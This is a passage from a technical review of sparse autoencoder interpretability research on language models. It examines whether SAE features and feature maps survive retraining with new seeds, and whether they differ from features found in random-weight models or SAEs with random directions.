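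Li and colleagues also describe the result inconsistently. They write that the cloud is strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and that clustering entropy is reduced in those layers. By their definition, stronger clustering means higher clustering entropy. They may have plotted the entropy H itself, which does fall when points cluster. But H also falls when a cloud shrinks without clustering. For example, halving every distance in 100 dimensions lowers H by 69 nats.

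These problems don't affect the eigenvalue slopes. The missing ½ may be only a misprint, which someone could check in the public code. Until then, the clustering entropy is not usable evidence that features cluster more in the middle layers.

A corrected formula would still give a biased estimate of H. In 100 dimensions, even the nearest of 16,384 points is so far away that the density changes a lot within the ball. For points drawn from a Gaussian, the estimate would be roughly 15 too high. Running the same estimator on 16,384 Gaussian points with the same covariance as the features, and comparing the two results, would correct for this bias and cancel the missing log V.

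If the real features have lower entropy, their cloud isn't Gaussian, but it doesn't necessarily have clusters. If rare features lie mostly along the widest axes and common ones don't, the mixture has lower entropy than a single Gaussian, even if each group is smooth. Drawing each random point using the covariance of features with similar frequency would largely remove this effect. Any remaining difference would be much better evidence of clusters.

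## Whether the structure survives retraining and random controls

Most of the maps, clusters and lobes described so far come from a single training run of one SAE. SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations can produce a different dictionary and perhaps a different map. A map that is the same in every run might still reflect the text more than what the language model has learned. Researchers have tested for both problems by retraining SAEs with new seeds and by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

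### Matching two dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with finding each feature's counterpart. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine between their decoder vectors. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner and maximizes total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

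Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.6 with B2, two features in the other dictionary, while A2 has a cosine of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, both A1 and A2 have a match under nearest-neighbor matching, but only A2 does under one-to-one matching.

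A cosine threshold of 0.7 rules out chance matches, since in 768 dimensions it is about 19 standard deviations from the mean for random directions. But it allows matches between directions about 45 degrees apart, and the compass features in GPT-2 Small formed a cluster at the same threshold. A feature can therefore count as recovered when the second dictionary contains only a similar one.

### How many features return

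Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the neurons in one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and nearest-neighbor matching gave almost the same figure. The share was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

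Training more SAEs with different seeds only slowly reduces the share of features without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these unmatched features have sensible labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10.

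In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched when a much smaller SAE, with only 15 features, was retrained with five seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tracked individual features across many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2, again with the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They matched features by nearest neighbor, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features.

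The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so two runs share about 75% of their features on average. That is much higher than the 42% in Pythia-160M, but this dictionary was half as large and a match didn't depend on the encoder weights.

The average doesn't show how much features differ in how often they reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. One of their tables lists 52% of features as stable and 10% as unstable, while another lists 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setup. Most features therefore return almost always or almost never, but 38% to 47% fall in between.

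They also compared types of SAE on the same layer, each with 16,384 features. One type, Hierarchical TopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
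| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but has the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones. This is mildly encouraging for the published maps, because Bricken and colleagues used ReLU SAEs and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU.

The results also vary by model. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 56% of features were stable and only 1.3% were unstable. Li and colleagues found their lobes at the same layer and dictionary size, but in a different type of SAE. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2.

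More training data removes only part of the instability. Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data. One type of SAE reconstructed almost as well with 50 million tokens as with 500 million, but only 29% of its features had a close match in the SAE trained on all 500 million. With 5 million tokens, 2% did.

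### What the unstable features do

In GPT-2, the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more.

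Stable and unstable features also have different labels. Among features whose labels predicted their activity reasonably well, 39% of the unstable ones had "substring" in their label, compared with 11% of the stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in the labels of 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to "wr" at the start of a word, while a typical stable one responds to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

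Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar imbalance using activation similarity instead of decoder cosine. They ranked features by energy, or mean squared activation. In SAEs for three small language models, the weakest features, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between seeds. A map gives weak and strong features one dot each, so maps of two SAEs could differ more than the SAEs' reconstructions do.

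### Repeatable subspaces

Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another run, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used the effective rank to measure how many dimensions each group uses. Its formula is the same as the one for Bereska and colleagues' number of effective features, but with the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions in place of the features' total activations. If the directions spread equally over r dimensions, the effective rank is r. With equal numbers of features in each group, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones.

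They then took the main axes of the unstable features in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable directions in another SAE lay along them. These axes captured almost as much as the second SAE's own axes did. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their decoder directions in one run also worked about as well in another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7, compared with roughly 0.2 for labeling every feature unstable.

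The proposed explanation is that many different sets of directions can cover a shared subspace equally well, so the SAE can learn any of them. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on 32-dimensional artificial data. Eighty of the true features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

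The freedom to place features anywhere in the plane can't fully explain that low rate. A random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of being within a cosine of 0.7 of any given direction there. If a second SAE had even ten features at random angles in the plane, about 95% of the first SAE's features there would find a match. So either many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or few lay in it. The experiment shows that true features crowded into a few dimensions are hard to recover individually, but the authors acknowledge that it doesn't prove the same cause is at work in GPT-2.

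### Would the map look the same?

These results suggest that a map's regions could be more repeatable than its individual features. If three-quarters of features reappear after retraining and the losses are spread evenly, a feature that reappears would keep seven or eight of its ten neighbors on average. A region with hundreds of features would lose some and gain others but could keep its subject and its position relative to other regions.

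The subspace result is weaker support for this than it may seem. An effective rank of 59% to 65% means about 450 to 500 dimensions, so the subspace is large. Every run also used the same activations, whose uneven spread could by itself push the unstable features toward the same axes. Even if two dictionaries occupy the same subspace, their features can be arranged differently inside it. For example, one dictionary could have a distinct group for legal text while the other does not.

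No known study has compared the maps or lobes of SAEs trained with different seeds. Li and colleagues' lobes come from one SAE, so nobody knows whether another seed would give the same lobes. Other Gemma Scope SAEs can't be used to test this, because DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Gemma Scope 2, however, includes SAEs that differ only in their seed.

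With two such SAEs, a researcher could find the lobes in each separately, match the features one-to-one, and check how often matched features fall in corresponding lobes. Leaving out the unmatched features would overstate the agreement, so the researcher could also train a classifier on the decoder directions and lobes of one SAE and use it to predict the lobes of the unmatched features in the other. For a flat map, the researcher could compare the average cosines between regions in the two dictionaries, which avoids the differences that UMAP's own seed introduces.

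### Training for consistency

Song and colleagues dispute the pessimism about seeds, arguing that researchers can get consistent features by choosing the right SAE and settings. They match the features of two dictionaries one to one and average the absolute cosines of the pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Every pair could have a cosine of 0.80, so this score doesn't mean that 80% of the features returned. They chose the settings that gave each type of SAE its highest score, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

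Their theoretical argument starts from a condition on the dictionary. Suppose that exactly k features are active on every token, and that no two different sets of activations with k active features produce the same output. If the SAE also reconstructs perfectly, then enough suitable examples determine the whole dictionary, apart from the order of the features and the scale of each direction. For N features, the theorem uses this many examples:

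k × (N choose k)²

For 16,384 features with only two active at a time, the theorem's sample count is about 36 quadrillion. SAEs train on billions of tokens with dozens of active features, and they never reconstruct their inputs perfectly. The theorem explains how consistency is possible, but it doesn't guarantee it for any real SAE.

In Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the results depended on how closely the number of SAE features matched the number of true features. When the two numbers were equal, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. A TopK SAE with 160 features for 80 true ones still recovered the true directions (0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare features differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, agreement fell to 0.60.

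A real dictionary may have both problems, with spare features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In Pythia-160M, matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial data with 3,200 true features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common but 43% when their frequencies varied widely, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. So the edges of a map, where a reader might hope to find rare and surprising concepts, are probably its least repeatable part.

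It is unclear which type of SAE is most consistent. TopK did best in Song and colleagues' comparison, but ReLU was more stable than TopK in the two other studies. One reason may be that many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE were very rarely active, which lowers consistency when it is averaged over the whole dictionary.

Another approach is to restrict the directions an SAE can learn. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to points derived from the training data, and their developers tested them on vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction. They had more success pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. A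 pooled dictionary would be a good basis for a map, especially if the color of each dot showed how often its feature reappears.

However, features that recur across runs aren't necessarily features of the model. Retraining can expose accidents of initialization, but not a distortion that the shared training objective causes in every run. For example, absorption could leave a gap in the feature for words starting with S regardless of the seed.

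### Retraining the language model

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models with different seeds and a separate SAE on each. For each feature in one SAE, they found the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. Each feature had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron, which may account for some of the difference.

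This is good evidence that two models trained on the same text lead to many of the same features. It doesn't show whether the features are arranged in the same way. The decoder directions of two models can't be compared directly, but the angles between features within each model can. If the arrangement is the same and the features for base64 letters and digits are close in one model, their counterparts should be close in the other. Bricken and colleagues compared the features' activations and effects but not these angles. The closest evidence may be a study by Lan and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues cite as showing that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models.

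### Language models that have learned nothing

Features that recur across trained models could still come mainly from the text. Bricken and colleagues tested this with their shuffled one-layer model. They could make little sense of its features, apart from those for single tokens, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. They tested what the features respond to but didn't report whether the shuffled model's features also form tight groups, so we can't tell from this control how much of their map depends on training.

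Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized either all of a model's weights or all except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

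In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. In the largest model, the scores for the two versions overlapped, but scores fell almost to chance when every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network apparently preserves enough information about the input token for an SAE to find features with accurate labels.

The features of the trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens they responded to, which Heap and colleagues measured. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random ones they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Better evidence is that the feature responds to many different words with a shared meaning.

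The random models would make useful controls for a map, although neither experiment compares decoder directions. In the version that keeps its trained embeddings, "northern" and "southern" start with similar vectors, so their features could be close even though the later layers have learned nothing. A fully random model might also produce a code region, because its attention layers still mix information from earlier tokens and could give all the activations in a code file a shared component. Running Li and colleagues' lobe tests on both versions would show how much of the result depends on learning.

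Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that the directions SAEs find repeatedly depend on the model's training, not just on the English text it processes. They trained SAEs with several seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. Feature labels could still score highly, but the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, and this held across a wide range of matching thresholds. The result covers only individual directions, not the angles between them or larger regions.

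### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained these restricted SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini used the features' descriptions to predict which passages activated them and was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAEs were also about as good as ordinary ones for changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

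This control separates labels from positions more sharply than the random language models do. At least 64% of each direction's squared length (0.8²) comes from its own random start. If the starting directions are spread evenly, the average cosine within a large group of features can't be much above 0.36. A large cluster with an average cosine of 0.7 would therefore be impossible, yet the labels are nearly as accurate as usual.

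The SAEs with completely fixed random directions still had high label scores, but their reconstructions explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. Korznikov and colleagues didn't map any of these dictionaries or look for lobes in them.

An SAE with fixed random directions would be a particularly good control for lobes. Li and colleagues compared their features with random vectors unrelated to when the features were active. In an SAE with fixed directions, the encoder still learns to activate each feature where its direction helps the reconstruction. If Gemma's activations differ for code along some axis, features that happen to point slightly along that axis would be active more often in code. A classifier might then predict the lobes from directions that were never learned. If it were about as accurate as it is for the real SAE, the link between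 lobes and directions would come from Gemma's activations and wouldn't require any regions in the dictionary.
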